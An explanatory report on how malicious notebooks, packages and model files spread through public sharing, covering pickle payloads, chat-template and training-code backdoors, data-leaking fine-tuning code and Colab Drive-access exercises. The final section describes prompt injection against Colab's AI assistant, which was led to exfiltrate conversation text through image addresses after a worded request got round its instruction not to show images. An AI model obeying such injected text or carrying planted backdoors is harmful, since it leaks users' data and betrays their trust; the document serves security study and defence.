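# How malicious notebooks and machine learning models spread through public sharing

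## How notebooks, models and packages carry code

A computational notebook is a document that combines text, runnable code and the saved results of that code. The most common kind is the Jupyter notebook, an .ipynb file whose format comes from the open-source Jupyter project. People who build machine learning systems routinely reuse notebooks that strangers wrote. They also reuse packages, which are units of software that an installer fetches from a registry such as PyPI (for Python) or npm (for JavaScript), and trained models, which anyone can upload to a model hub such as Hugging Face. Notebooks, packages and models are all artefacts, meaning things that one person publishes and another reuses. Reusing an artefact often means running its author's code, and an attacker can publish one as easily as anybody else. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker puts harmful content into something that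 victims obtain from a third party, instead of breaking into the victims' computers.

### One ordinary session

Consider a student who is working through a tutorial on language models. She finds a notebook on GitHub, the code-sharing site, and opens it in Google Colab, a hosted notebook service, meaning a website that runs notebooks on the provider's machines. She picks the menu item that runs every cell. The notebook installs two packages, imports them, downloads a model, loads it and sends it a test question. Code by strangers can run at five points:

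- When the first code cell runs, the notebook author's code runs.
- During installation, the authors of the two packages may get to run code, and so may the authors of any further packages that those two depend on.
- On import, code inside the packages runs.
- When the model loads, its uploader may get to run code, depending on the file format and on settings in the notebook.
- When the question goes to the model, a formatting script that came with the model prepares the text.

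The student made one decision. The notebook's author made the others for her, including which packages to install and which model to trust.

This is all normal. *A Systematic Literature Review of Software Engineering Research on Jupyter Notebook* (Siddik, Li and Bezemer, 2025) reports that notebooks are popular in teaching partly because students do not need to install software on their own machines. According to Google's *Frequently Asked Questions*, sharing a Colab notebook shares its text, code, output and comments, but not the machine it ran on or the libraries there, so Google recommends including cells that install whatever the notebook needs.

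### Inside an .ipynb file

A notebook is a text file in JSON, a common notation for structured data. Jupyter's *The Notebook file format* defines three types of cell. Markdown cells hold formatted text and sometimes images. Code cells hold source code, a number that records the order in which the cell last ran, and a list of outputs, which can be printed text, pictures, structured data or error messages. Raw cells hold material that matters only when someone converts the notebook to another format. The file also has metadata, where authors and programs can put almost anything, such as names, tags, the programming language and display settings, including one that hides a cell's source code.

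A notebook's saved outputs are stored as data in the file, so they may not match the code above them. Someone can change the code after it produces a chart or an accuracy score, or type the output in by hand. Reading the cells from top to bottom may not show how they were run either, because users can run them in any order and as often as they like. Siddik and colleagues cite a finding that about 36% of notebooks on GitHub did not execute in linear order.

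### The kernel and its permissions

The kernel, a separate process that usually runs Python, executes a notebook's code. According to Jupyter's *Architecture*, the user works in a browser, and a Jupyter server loads and saves the file. When the user runs a cell, the server passes that cell's code to the kernel, which never receives the whole document. A user can therefore open, read and edit a notebook on a machine that has no suitable kernel.

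Jupyter's security policy rests on this separation. Jupyter states that "the whole point of Jupyter is arbitrary code execution," and its developers don't want to limit what a notebook can do. They do want to prevent code from running just because a user has opened somebody else's notebook. Saved outputs can contain JavaScript, which is why Jupyter also has a trust mechanism. Once the user runs a cell, the policy treats its code as trusted and lets it do anything. fecon236's *Security of Jupyter notebooks* quotes a core developer who advises readers to look at each code cell and decide whether it seems reasonable. This is fair advice for ten lines of arithmetic, but it helps much less when the cell mainly installs a package with thousands of lines of code that the user hasn't read.

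Code in a notebook cell can do anything that the kernel's process is allowed to do on the machine where it runs. On a laptop, the kernel normally runs under the user's own account, so the code needs no administrator rights to read the user's documents, the keys they use to log in to other computers and any passwords the account can reach, and to send them over the network.

On Colab, code runs in a virtual machine that is private to the user's account. Google deletes the machine after it has been idle for a while, and notebooks on the free tier run for at most 12 hours. A payload, the part of a malicious artefact that does the harm, has no personal files to read there at first, and it disappears with the machine. This protection weakens once the user connects something valuable. Mounting Google Drive to load data gives any code in the notebook access to every file in the Drive. Google usually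 asks for this permission again with each new machine, and it does not remount the Drive automatically for a notebook that another user has edited. Users can also attach Colab to a "local runtime", such as their own computer, and the code then runs there even though the browser tab looks much the same.

### Packages: at installation or on import

Installing a package copies files and may also run code. A Python package that comes as source code can include a build script that runs during installation, and npm packages can declare installation scripts. A prebuilt Python package, known as a wheel, has no build script to run, so its code normally runs only when a program imports it. That is still enough for an attacker, because importing a Python module can execute arbitrary code, as Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* warns.

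Whether a package's code runs at installation or at import hardly matters to the student, because her notebook does both within seconds and with the same permissions. It matters more to someone who installs a package only to look at it.

### Models that run code when they load

A trained model consists mostly of numbers, called weights, but loading one can also run code if it is saved as a pickle, a Python file format that is common for models. A pickle stores a sequence of instructions for rebuilding an object, and Python carries them out one by one when it loads the file. These instructions can import a function by name and call it with arguments that the file supplies. A pickle cannot contain a new function of its own, but this restriction offers little protection because the file can name one of Python's built-in functions for executing text as code. In Hugging Face's demonstration, the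 inserted code runs and the original data then loads intact, so a victim may have a working model and no reason for suspicion.

Python's developers changed the documentation in *bpo-37977* (2019), replacing a milder warning with the statement that pickle "is not secure". Pickle is nonetheless an integral part of several machine learning file formats, as the technology news site LWN notes, and in *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) the security firm Trail of Bits still called its use by major frameworks pervasive.

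Loading software has become stricter. Since version 2.6, PyTorch, a widely used machine learning framework, has by default loaded files in a restricted mode, in which a file can import only the functions needed to rebuild arrays of numbers and some other simple types. The documentation for *torch.load* still includes a warning never to load data from an untrusted source.

Formats other than pickle can also carry a payload. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) presents ModelShield, a tool that observes what a model does to the computer both while it loads and during inference, when it processes an input. It covers inference because some formats store operations as well as weights. In TensorFlow's SavedModel format, for example, an attacker can misuse legitimate operations to leak files or run code. A payload in any of these formats has the privileges of the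 process that runs the model.

A model can also come with separate Python files, typically because the standard software doesn't include its design. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, is meant to run these files only if the user sets a flag named trust_remote_code. Some models need this flag, but in a tutorial the notebook's author has usually already set it, so a student consents to running the files when she runs the cell.

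### Why safetensors holds only numbers and GGUF holds a template

Hugging Face designed the safetensors format to replace pickle. Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors* specifies a file with three parts: eight bytes that give the length of the header, a JSON header that lists each array's name, number type, shape and position, and a single block that holds the numbers without gaps. The header may include notes, but only as plain strings. The loader looks up positions and reads numbers, and the format has no instruction that could make it do anything else. PyTorch's *Safetensors* states that loading such a file cannot run arbitrary code. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* presents the results of a 2023 audit of the software by Trail of Bits, which persuaded Hugging Face and two partner organisations to move towards making safetensors their default.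 Transformers now picks the safetensors version of a model when one is available, according to Hugging Face's *Loading models*.

An attacker with access to training can still produce weights that make a model behave well until a certain phrase appears, and no file format prevents this. A typical safetensors repository also contains several configuration files, which can create another risk. OSV's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes how a crafted configuration file could make Transformers fetch and run Python code from an attacker's repository, with the victim's full permissions, even when the custom-code flag was not set. Version 5.3.0 fixed the flaw. In June, Red Hat's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) recorded another flaw in the same library that overrode the flag.

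GGUF, a format for running language models locally, puts everything in one file. The project that maintains it, ggml, aims to let users load a model with only that file, so a chat model's file needs more than the weights. The model learned from conversations in a fixed layout, with markers for the start and end of each turn. This layout differs between model families and also has to accommodate tools, images and reasoning. A script called the chat template produces it and is written in Jinja. *What's in a GGUF, besides the weights*, a post from NobodyWho, a developer of software for local models, calls Jinja a programming language, "no doubt about it". The template for Google's Gemma 4 is about 250 lines long, and the user's software executes it each time a message is added to the conversation.

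A template can do much less than a pickle, provided that the software confines it. In 2024 researchers found that llama-cpp-python did not, so a template could run any code on the machine. Even a confined template can change the text that the model receives, and so change the model's behaviour. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* that an attacker needs only a legitimate GGUF file, an altered template and an account on a model hub. The upload would not look odd, because developers typically release full-size weights, and volunteers then compress them and publish the GGUF versions that people actually use. Fogel and colleagues counted over 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026, but those files contained only 3,130 distinct templates, so reviewing them all is at least conceivable.

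### Malicious, flawed and merely suspicious

An artefact is malicious if someone has deliberately put harmful code or instructions into it, and flawed if an honest mistake has left it open to attack. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* describes a flaw in PyTorch's restricted loading mode that, before version 2.10.0, let a crafted model file corrupt memory and potentially run code. A model file made to exploit this flaw would be malicious, but the flaw's existence does not show that anyone ever made one.

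Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* observes that code inside a model file is not proof of bad intent. Ali and Case call a model malicious only if they see it do something harmful. They applied this rule to the 84 supposedly malicious files in an existing test collection. Of these, 23 ran and did no harm, and 16 of the 23 only printed text. Many of these 23 look like proofs of concept, which show that an attack is possible without hurting anyone. The rule can also miss real attacks. Another nine files escaped detection at first because they needed Windows or a package that the test machine lacked. Any count of malicious models therefore depends a good deal on how researchers define "malicious" and how they test the files.

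### Five steps from upload to harm

An attack of this kind succeeds only if the attacker publishes an artefact, someone finds and opens it, and its code runs and does harm.

| Step | Notebook | Package | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish | Upload to a public site, or share a link | Register a name on PyPI or npm | Upload to a model hub |
| Be found | Search, a course page, a message from a colleague | An install command, or another package's list of requirements | Hub search, or a line in a tutorial |
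| Be opened | Open the file in Jupyter or a hosted service | Download and install | Download and load |
| Run | The user runs a cell | Installation or import | Loading, inference, or each new message |
| Do harm | Whatever the kernel may do | Whatever the installing or importing program may do | Whatever the loading program may do; a confined template can only alter the model's input |

An attack can fail at any of these steps. A careful reader can open a notebook, inspect the code and close it before anything runs. Someone who loads a pickle without restrictions has no such chance to stop between loading the file and running its code. In Colab, the service's AI agent can also run cells as part of a plan it has first shown to the user. Download counts, the figure that hubs and registries most often publish, measure a step in the middle of this sequence. They include downloads by automated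 copying tools and security scanners, and they don't show how many people ran the code.

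## Threat models: how a shared notebook can be turned against its user

A threat model describes a possible attack, including who the attacker is, what they control, what they want, and what the victim could notice. Researchers often test one by building the attack and running it on their own machines. A successful test proves the attack can work and shows which conditions it needs, but it can't show how often real attackers use it, because the researchers played the attacker themselves.

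The most basic condition is that the altered notebook reaches somebody.

### Public routes

Anyone with a free GitHub account can publish a notebook, and anyone who finds it can run it with little effort. Colab opens public notebooks from GitHub without asking for authorisation, according to notebook.community's *Using Google Colab with GitHub*, a copy of Google's guide. Willison (2018) pointed out that users only need to replace the first part of the notebook's web address. Google's *Open in Colab*, a browser extension with 100,000 users, does this for them. marimo's *Badge Generator* makes buttons that authors can place in a repository or on a web page to open a notebook in molab, another hosted notebook service. Such links work for any public notebook, so a familiar logo on the button doesn't mean anybody has checked the code.

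Notebook galleries collect the work of many authors on one site. People who read Google's guide on notebook.community depend on the site's operator as well as Google.

A notebook linked from a course page carries the teacher's authority. UT Arlington's *How to use Google Colab and Github* sends students to the lecturer's public GitHub repository, where they pick a file that opens in Colab ready to run. It tells them to click "RUN ANYWAY" if Colab shows a warning and they trust the source. *Using Google Colab*, a page of the free online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, tells readers to click the button to ignore the warning and doesn't mention trust. This advice is reasonable for the textbook's own notebooks, but readers who get used to it may well dismiss the same warning on a stranger's notebook.

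### Direct routes

A notebook can also arrive by e-mail, in a chat, through a shared drive or from a colleague. The attacker then needs a believable sender and reason. In *DevPhish*, Siadati, Jafarikhah and colleagues (2024) collected 198 attacks on software supply chains and sorted the tricks played on developers into six categories, two of which closely fit direct sharing. The first is stealing accounts. Attackers sent Dropbox employees e-mails that imitated a software-building service, then copied 130 code repositories. The second is persuading a developer to run a project. One group posed as security researchers, with profile pictures and Twitter accounts, and offered a demonstration of a supposedly unknown software flaw. A notebook would suit this trick because running it is a normal way to look at somebody's analysis, and security testers have tried the approach with shared Colab notebooks.

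Colab notebooks in Google Drive have the same sharing settings as other documents. University of Georgia's *Google Colab* lists three permission levels: viewers can only look, commenters can add comments, and editors can change the notebook. An attacker who takes over one editor's account can therefore alter the notebook without changing its name or moving it from the project's usual folder.

Sometimes people copy only a few lines of code. Siadati and colleagues cite a study of 72,483 code snippets from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, which found 99 vulnerable snippets that had spread to 2,859 projects on GitHub. Nobody has established whether any of the snippets were written to cause harm. People also copy code between notebooks, and a pasted cell has no record of where it came from.

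| Route | What the attacker must control | What the recipient can check |
|---|---|---|
| Code repository | Their own account, or a trusted author's | The owner's name and the history of changes |
| Notebook gallery | An account there, or the original that the gallery copies | Whether the copy matches the original |
| Course page | The page, or the repository it links to | Where the link leads |
| Link that opens a hosted service | A public notebook, and a place to post the link | The repository's name in the address |
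| E-mail or chat | Any account and a good story, or a known sender's account | Whether the sender confirms it by another channel |
| Shared drive | An account with editing rights | The list of editors and earlier versions |
| Colleague's copy | The source that the colleague used | Where the colleague got it |

On every route, the recipient can also read the cells before running anything, though hardly all the packages those cells install. This check is safe only if opening the file is safe, and software flaws sometimes make it unsafe. *Exploring the Jupyter Ecosystem* (2025) cites a JupyterLab flaw that a crafted notebook could exploit as soon as a user opened it.

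### Three scenarios for models, applied to notebooks

Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) describe a threat model for trained models that come with their own Python files, then measure how common such files are, in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*. They assume an attacker who has an account on a model hub and can upload or modify models. Their three scenarios are a malicious fork, a hijacked account and tampering in transit.

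In a malicious fork, the attacker copies a harmless model, adds a payload to its Python files and publishes the result as an improved or compatible version. Victims have to choose this copy over the original and then set the custom-code flag. Nearly the same attack works with notebooks, and it is easier because users expect to run a notebook's code and don't have to set a flag. They also have good reasons to prefer a copy, which may repair an outdated tutorial or translate it into their language. A notebook file doesn't prove who wrote it, because anyone can type any author's name into its metadata. Siadati and colleagues describe a similar attack on ordinary software, in which attackers automatically cloned GitHub repositories, added malicious code and published the copies under similar names.

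A hijacked account is more dangerous for each victim because the name, badges and download count are genuine. For notebooks, the equivalent is a stolen GitHub account or the stolen account of someone with editing rights. The attack may spread more slowly than it would with a model, because a program that loads a model by name can pick up an altered version without anyone noticing, while many notebook users work from a copy they saved earlier. According to AguaClara's *Colab and Github Workflow*, Colab opens a GitHub notebook as a new read-only version, separate from the original. A user who saves that version keeps the old code even if someone later tampers with the repository. This protection is only partial, because a saved notebook that installs the latest release of a package fetches that package again on each new Colab machine.

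Tampering in transit fits notebooks least well. The original model stays clean, but the attacker changes the files before they reach the user, for instance on a mirror site or in the folder where the loading software keeps its downloads. A notebook that a user opens from GitHub in Colab passes between two large companies over an encrypted connection, which few attackers could interfere with. Small services in between are more likely weak points. *githubtocolab* describes a free service that redirects the browser to Colab when the user adds "tocolab" after "github" in a notebook's address. Whoever controls that domain could send visitors to a different notebook. There is no sign that anyone has done so, and a careful user would see the wrong repository name in the address. A shared folder on a laboratory's server is more exposed, since anybody who can write to it can replace the file. Packages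 and models that the notebook downloads face the same risks in transit as they do anywhere else.

Siddiq and colleagues add that some risks need no malicious author. A contributor may mistakenly publish insecure code or leave a password in a file, and an attacker can exploit it later. They also describe a circle of trust in which users rely on the platform's defaults and reputation, the platform relies on contributors to publish safely, and contributors rely on the platform to check and isolate code, so each party can reasonably believe that another is doing the checking.

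### Taking over the machine or spoiling the model

An attacker's code in a notebook can serve one of two aims. The more familiar is to take over the machine or steal its credentials. The code may be an infostealer, which collects passwords, session cookies, keys and cryptocurrency wallets and sends them to the attacker, or it may open a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's machine that lets the attacker run commands on it. Both can work within seconds, regardless of what the notebook was meant to compute, but they must contact the attacker, so a user who blocks or monitors network access has some chance of stopping them.

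The other aim is to spoil the model that the notebook trains. *Hidden Data Privacy Breaches in Federated Learning* (2024) calls this code poisoning, in which an attacker stealthily adds harmful code to the training process. It can work on a machine with no network connection, because the damage is in the finished model that the user takes away. But the attacker gains nothing if the user deletes the model after the tutorial. The more likely victim is a company or research group that adapts a public notebook to its own data and then uses the model.

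At least one real case resembles this second aim. In 2024 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern for sabotaging an AI project. Because the intern was an insider, we can infer little from the case about strangers who publish notebooks.

### Blind backdoors

A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a trigger the attacker chose. In earlier research, attackers planted backdoors by altering the training data or by training the model themselves. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) showed in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* that an attacker who controls only part of the training code can also plant one. They call the attack blind because the attacker never sees the data, the training run or the finished model.

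The attack targets the loss, a number that measures how wrong a model's answers are. During training, the program computes the loss on a batch of examples and then adjusts the model's weights to reduce it, many thousands of times. The model learns whatever makes this number smaller. The altered code changes what the number measures:

1. It computes the ordinary loss, ℓₘ, on the user's own examples.
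2. It makes copies of some examples, adds the trigger to them and gives them the labels that the attacker wants.
3. It computes a second loss, ℓₜ, which is small only if the model gives the attacker's labels for these copies.
4. It combines the losses into one number and hands this to the rest of the training program:

**ℓ = α₀ℓₘ + α₁ℓₜ + α₂ℓₑ**

The last term, ℓₑ, is optional and penalises traits that a backdoor detector would look for. The rest of the program is unchanged and reduces ℓ as it would any other loss, so it trains the model for both the user's task and the attacker's.

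The difficulty lies in the weights α₀, α₁ and α₂. If the trigger's loss counts for too little, the model never learns the backdoor, and if it counts for too much, the model gets worse at its real job and the user may notice. The right balance depends on data that the attacker can't see, so the code works it out during training. For each loss it computes the gradient, ∇ℓ, which is the direction of change in the model's weights that would increase that loss fastest. It then chooses values of α that are not negative, add up to 1 and make the combined gradient

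**α₀∇ℓₘ + α₁∇ℓₜ + α₂∇ℓₑ**

as short as possible. A small step against this combined gradient reduces all the losses together, whenever such a step exists.

The researchers tried the attack on four kinds of task. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the user's task and the percentage of inputs with the trigger that produced the attacker's chosen answer. Both percentages appear first for a clean model and then for a backdoored one.

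| User's task | Trigger and hidden behaviour | User's task, clean → backdoored | Hidden task, clean → backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise objects, trained from scratch | Nine-pixel pattern: answer "hen" | 65.3 → 65.3 | 0 → 99 |
| Recognise objects, pre-trained model | Nine-pixel pattern: answer "hen" | 69.1 → 69.1 | 0 → 99 |
| Recognise objects, pre-trained model | One pixel: answer "hen" | 69.1 → 68.9 | 0 → 99 |
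| Recognise objects, pre-trained model | A toy in the scene: answer "hen" | 69.1 → 68.7 | 0 → 99 |
| Read two-digit numbers | Pixel patterns: add or multiply the digits | 95.8 → 96.0 | 1 → 95 |
| Count faces in a photo | One pixel: identify four people | 87.3 → 86.9 | 4 → 62 |
| Judge whether film reviews are positive | The name "Ed Wood": answer "positive" | 91.4 → 91.3 | 53 → 98 |

The film-review attack is perhaps the most worrying because the attacker doesn't have to alter the input. Any review that mentions the director Ed Wood triggers the backdoor. The face-counting attack has a stricter requirement, because the attacker's code must identify the people in each photo to train the hidden task, using either information stored with the image or its own face recogniser.

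In the two-digit test, automatic weighting improved accuracy on the user's task only slightly, from 94.5% with a weight of 0.33 on each loss to 96.0%. With equal weights, the hidden addition and multiplication still worked at least 93% of the time. A blind attacker couldn't have known in advance that equal weights would do so well, but the attack may sometimes work well enough without automatic weighting.

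The extra calculations slow training and use more memory. To limit this, the code can wait until training is nearly finished or alter only some of the batches. In the film-review test, a version that altered one batch in ten lowered accuracy by about 0.2 or 0.3 percentage points. A user could notice the slowdown only if they knew how long training should take on the same hardware, and somebody trying out a new notebook usually doesn't.

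Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov then used the evasion term against two detection methods, one that searches for small triggers and one that examines which part of an image a model relies on. They also tested the basic attack against a training method that limits the influence of unusual examples. The attack survived because it adds its hidden objective to every batch. The backdoor still worked at least 99% of the time, and accuracy on the user's task fell by no more than 0.9 points. People who train a model themselves on data they trust also have little reason to use these defences.

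The researchers propose a defence that compares the sequence of calculations in every training step with a reference version that an expert has checked and signed. The attack's extra losses add calculations, so the two would no longer match. This should work if the attacker can alter only the loss code. Whoever writes a notebook usually controls much more, including the training loop and the cell that reports the accuracy, and a stranger's tutorial comes with no signed reference. A hostile notebook could therefore succeed with a simpler method than the blind attack. The experiments did not involve notebooks or unsuspecting users, though. For the film reviews, the researchers put their code into a modified copy of the Transformers library and ran the training themselves.

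### Training code that makes a model leak

Later researchers used the same access to steal information about the training data. *A Method to Facilitate Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Learning Models* (Chen and Pattabiraman, 2024) describes an attack that alters both the loss and the structure of the model to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. This can be sensitive if the records are, for example, those of a clinic's patients. The altered code makes the model memorise additional artificial examples, each tied to a real one. The attacker later queries the finished model with an artificial example, and the answer reveals whether the corresponding record was used in training.

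The first version of Chen and Pattabiraman's attack identified only 52% of the training records while wrongly flagging 0.1% of other records, and it raised the model's error rate by about 16%. After they changed how the model processes the mixture of real and artificial examples, the attack identified over 99% on average and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Standard privacy audits gave about the same results for the altered models as for clean ones. The researchers assume that users test a model's accuracy but don't read the code, and they cite a survey in which more than 64% of participants, on average, admitted to using outside code without inspecting it.

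*Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that steals private training data. The target is an organisation that further trains a public language model on private text, on machines with no outside connection, and then offers the model to the public. The Python files that came with the model search the text for strings that look like keys or personal identifiers and train the model to memorise them. The attacker can later retrieve the strings using only questions sent to the public service.

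Li and colleagues tested the attack by planting artificial secrets that made up about 0.37% of the training text. With a model of about three billion parameters, they recovered between 98% and 100% of the secrets exactly, and scores on the user's task fell by less than 3%. When they added more secrets, raising the share to 0.68%, the recovery rate on one dataset fell to 67%. Four code scanners gave no warning, and 30 code reviews by two AI models failed to identify the attack. Differential privacy, a training method that limits how much a model can learn from any one example, stopped the attack completely. But it also erased more than half of what the model had gained from the extra training, and hostile model code could switch it off. They recommend not trusting custom model code by default.

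### Dependencies that weaken a model

An attacker can sabotage a model without changing its weights. *DiffusionHijack* (2026) presents an attack on image generators through the software that supplies their random numbers. Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2025) describe a more general method in *Supply-Chain Attacks in Machine Learning Frameworks*. All the Python packages in a program share the same memory, so any package can replace functions and values that belong to another. A minor package that the notebook's author may never have heard of can therefore change how the main machine learning framework behaves.

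A malicious package could replace the function that produces a model's answers, so that any input containing a secret pattern gets the answer the attacker wants. It could replace a safe method of shrinking images with an unsafe one, letting an attacker prepare a picture that turns into a quite different one when shrunk for the model. It could also block the requests a chatbot's operator sends to a separate service that checks for harmful prompts. Security tools typically look for suspicious network traffic or operating system commands, and these changes need not produce either. An attacker could put the same code in a notebook cell, but a package hides it better.

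The examples are proofs of concept, and Gao and colleagues did not measure how much less robust a working system became. They counted 305 direct and indirect dependencies for the Transformers library, compared with 14 for requests, a popular package for fetching web pages. An attacker who got control of any one of Transformers' dependencies might reach its users.

Researchers also collected 549,635 issues and proposed code changes from 50 popular machine learning projects on GitHub to see whether developers discuss this risk. They had two language models search these for known safeguards against supply-chain attacks. In a sample that two researchers checked by hand, about a fifth of the flagged items were irrelevant. Even with these false alarms, the models flagged only 3.1% of items for Transformers, 1.8% for TensorFlow and 1.4% for PyTorch. The range was similar for 50 popular Linux-related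 projects, so machine learning developers don't seem unusually careless. Many of the flagged discussions were not really about security. For example, developers often fixed the version of a package to make their results reproducible. When a contributor proposed removing two optional dependencies from PyTorch to reduce the risk of supply-chain attacks, the maintainers declined, and one doubted that removing the first dependency would add much value.

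## Security tests with shared Google Colab notebooks

In July 2022 the security tester Tony Piazza showed how a shared Colab notebook could give an attacker access to everything in a user's Google Drive. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, lists his work as case AML.CS0018 in *ATLAS* (2020), its public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. MITRE classes the staged attack as an exercise rather than an incident, and the record names no real victim.

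### From the shared link to an open Drive

The victim finds the notebook on a public website or gets a link from someone. When she tries to run it, Colab shows its usual warning, which she can dismiss. PyImageJ's *Introduction to Google Colab*, a tutorial for users of image-analysis software, explains that the warning appears for any notebook that Google didn't write and the user doesn't own.

One of the cells mounts Google Drive. The victim has little reason to find this odd, because people often keep training data or save finished models there. Colab then opens a dialog warning her that code in the notebook will be able to modify her Drive files and advising her to review the code before she agrees. According to MITRE, agreeing lets the notebook create, edit and delete any file in the Drive and view her Google Photos data and contacts. The dialog text in MITRE's record doesn't mention photos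 or contacts.

The hostile code can now search the Drive. Piazza's example looks for saved PyTorch models, then starts a server with a public web address that gives the attacker access to all the victim's files.

According to MITRE's summary, the request for Drive access appears when the notebook opens. But in MITRE's detailed list of steps, it appears when the cell that mounts Drive runs, which agrees with Google's documentation. This matters because the attacker's code may already be running by then. Refusing the request protects the victim's Drive, but not the data and keys in her session.

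The record has eight steps, which fit the sequence from publication to harm as follows:

| MITRE's step | What happens | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| S00 | The attacker writes a notebook with disguised harmful code | Preparation for publishing |
| S01 | The victim meets the notebook on a public site or receives it directly | Publish, be found, be opened |
| S02 | The victim runs the mounting cell and accepts the dialog | Run |
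| S03 | The victim runs the harmful code | Run |
| S04 | The code searches the Drive for private data and models | Do harm |
| S05 | The code opens a server, and the attacker copies files | Do harm |
| S06 | The victim loses control of her models | Do harm |
| S07 | The victim loses other private data and may suffer financially or in reputation | Do harm |

Half of the steps in MITRE's case describe harm. Only one covers publishing, finding and opening the notebook, and just one sentence of that step is about how the notebook reaches anyone. The case is therefore good evidence of what a hostile notebook can do once someone runs it, but it provides almost none about how such notebooks spread.

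Reviewing the code, as the dialog advises, also offers limited protection. MITRE notes that the harmful code can be disguised or stored in another file that the notebook downloads. Someone who reads every cell might see only an ordinary download.

The security company HiddenLayer summarised the work a year later in *The Use and Abuse of AI Cloud Services* (2023), identifying its author by the handle 4n7m4n. HiddenLayer added that a hostile notebook could also trick the user into opening a reverse shell, which would give the attacker lasting access to the Colab machine. This step doesn't require access to Drive.

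The exercise shows that someone who already runs a stranger's notebook can lose control of a whole Drive by accepting one more dialog. Piazza did not try the notebook on unsuspecting users, so the exercise doesn't show how many would accept. The number of possible victims is large. Google's Workspace Marketplace lists more than 98 million installations of Colab, though this includes people who tried it only once, because Colab installs automatically on first use. That figure can't be used to estimate harm without knowing how many of these people encounter a hostile notebook and how many would give it access.

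### What a session can reach by design

Colab gives all of a notebook's code access to a mounted Drive by design, so Piazza's attack needed no software flaw and should still be possible today. If the notebook installs a package or loads a pickle after the user mounts Drive, whoever made the package or pickle gets the same access as the notebook's author.

What notebook code can reach depends mainly on what the user has connected:

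| Connected to the session | What the code can reach | What remains after the session |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The virtual machine, and any data or keys the user puts there | Copies the attacker has already taken |
| Google Drive | Every file in the Drive | Stolen copies, and any changes or deletions in the Drive |
| Google Cloud credentials, in Colab Enterprise | Cloud data that the user's account may see or change | Stolen copies, and any changes to the cloud data |
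| A local runtime | Files on the user's own computer | Stolen copies, and anything the code did to the computer |

Deleting the virtual machine removes everything on it, so a reverse shell running there should stop working. Google's most expensive individual plan lets code run for up to 24 hours, twice the usual limit. A user who becomes suspicious can delete the machine at once from Colab's menu. Deleting it doesn't recover data that has already been sent elsewhere, and a stolen key still works until its owner cancels it.

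The attack could also spread through changes to the victim's Drive. Colab keeps users' notebooks there, so code with permission to edit every file could add a payload to the victim's own notebooks, and colleagues with access to those notebooks might then run it. MITRE's record does not include this step. Colab might hinder it by not automatically remounting Drive for a notebook that another user has edited, but Google doesn't say whether this safeguard applies to edits made through the victim's own account.

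Colab Enterprise, Google's version for companies, asks for similar consent. According to Google Cloud, a user can let notebook code use their credentials to see, edit, configure and delete Google Cloud data. The code can't exceed the permissions the company has given that user, so a junior analyst with access to one project exposes much less than an administrator.

Google's *Local runtimes* warns that a notebook connected to a local runtime could run any command on the user's computer, and it tells users to make sure they trust the author before connecting. Colab's function for mounting Google Drive doesn't work on a local runtime, which helps a little, but the notebook's code can still read any copies of the Drive files on the user's computer.

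Hive Security, an unsigned blog, reports that every Colab session holds a token, or temporary credential, for the user's whole Google account, and that Google considers it intended behaviour for notebook code to use it. The blog also reports that Google closed as "Won't Fix" a complaint about attackers directing malware through Colab. It does not quote Google on either point, and its description of the token is hard to reconcile with Colab's repeated requests for permission to mount Drive. *Advanced Integrations in Google Colab*, a university course page, does confirm that Colab's connections to other Google services use the logged-in user's credentials. It seems safest to assume that notebook code can use any access the user has granted during the session, and to treat the claim about the whole account as unconfirmed.

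Google has made two relevant changes to Colab since 2022, according to its *Release notes*. In July 2023 it added a notebook setting that runs the first cell automatically. This could remove a pause between opening a notebook and running it, but it is unclear from the notes whether the setting works on a notebook that someone else owns. In November 2023 Google added Secrets, a separate store for private keys. Hive Security explains that a notebook can read a stored key only after the user gives it permission, whereas any code in the session can read a key pasted into a cell.

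### A warning that depended on the file's owner

The warning about other people's notebooks is useful only if Colab correctly identifies whose notebook it is. In *Author spoofing in Google Colaboratory*, security researcher Zohar Shachar describes a way to make Colab misidentify the author. He reasoned that a notebook in Drive can have several contributors, so Colab must have a rule for deciding which of them is the author. He found that Colab used the file's current owner, and that an owner could transfer ownership to any other contributor.

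An attacker could write a hostile notebook, share it with the victim, make the victim its owner and then send the link. Colab would treat the notebook as the victim's own and omit the warning that names the author. The attacker could presumably also transfer ownership to a colleague the victim trusts, so the warning would name that colleague as the author.

Shachar reported the problem to Google's abuse team, which paid him $500. He published his account about a year and a half later, with a video of the attack, but he doesn't give the date of his report or any information about a fix. The reward shows that Google took the report seriously, but not whether the trick still works. PyImageJ's tutorial, written after Colab had added its Gemini chatbot, still describes a warning that depends on who owns the notebook, so the attack may still be possible if Drive allows an owner to transfer a file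 without the recipient's agreement.

Even a successful transfer would remove only the first warning. The victim would still have to accept the Drive dialog, because the attacker's edits should prevent automatic remounting. The trick would help more when the attacker wants something already in the session, such as a pasted key or an uploaded dataset, because no second dialog protects those. How much it helps also depends on how many people the first warning would have stopped, which Shachar did not measure.

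### Notebook text that steers the AI assistant

Colab's AI assistant, now called Gemini in Colab, also exposed users to prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in material that a language model will process and the model follows them as if they came from its user. A notebook's text can contain such instructions even if all its code is harmless.

*Google Colab AI* (2024), from the security blog Embrace The Red, describes an early weakness in Colab's AI assistant that the blog's author reported to Google on 29 November 2023. The assistant could display images from any website. Browsers fetch images automatically, and an image's address can contain other text, so a manipulated assistant could put part of the conversation into the address and send it to an attacker without the user clicking anything. Google had instructed the model not to display images, but the blog's author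 got around this with a carefully worded request.

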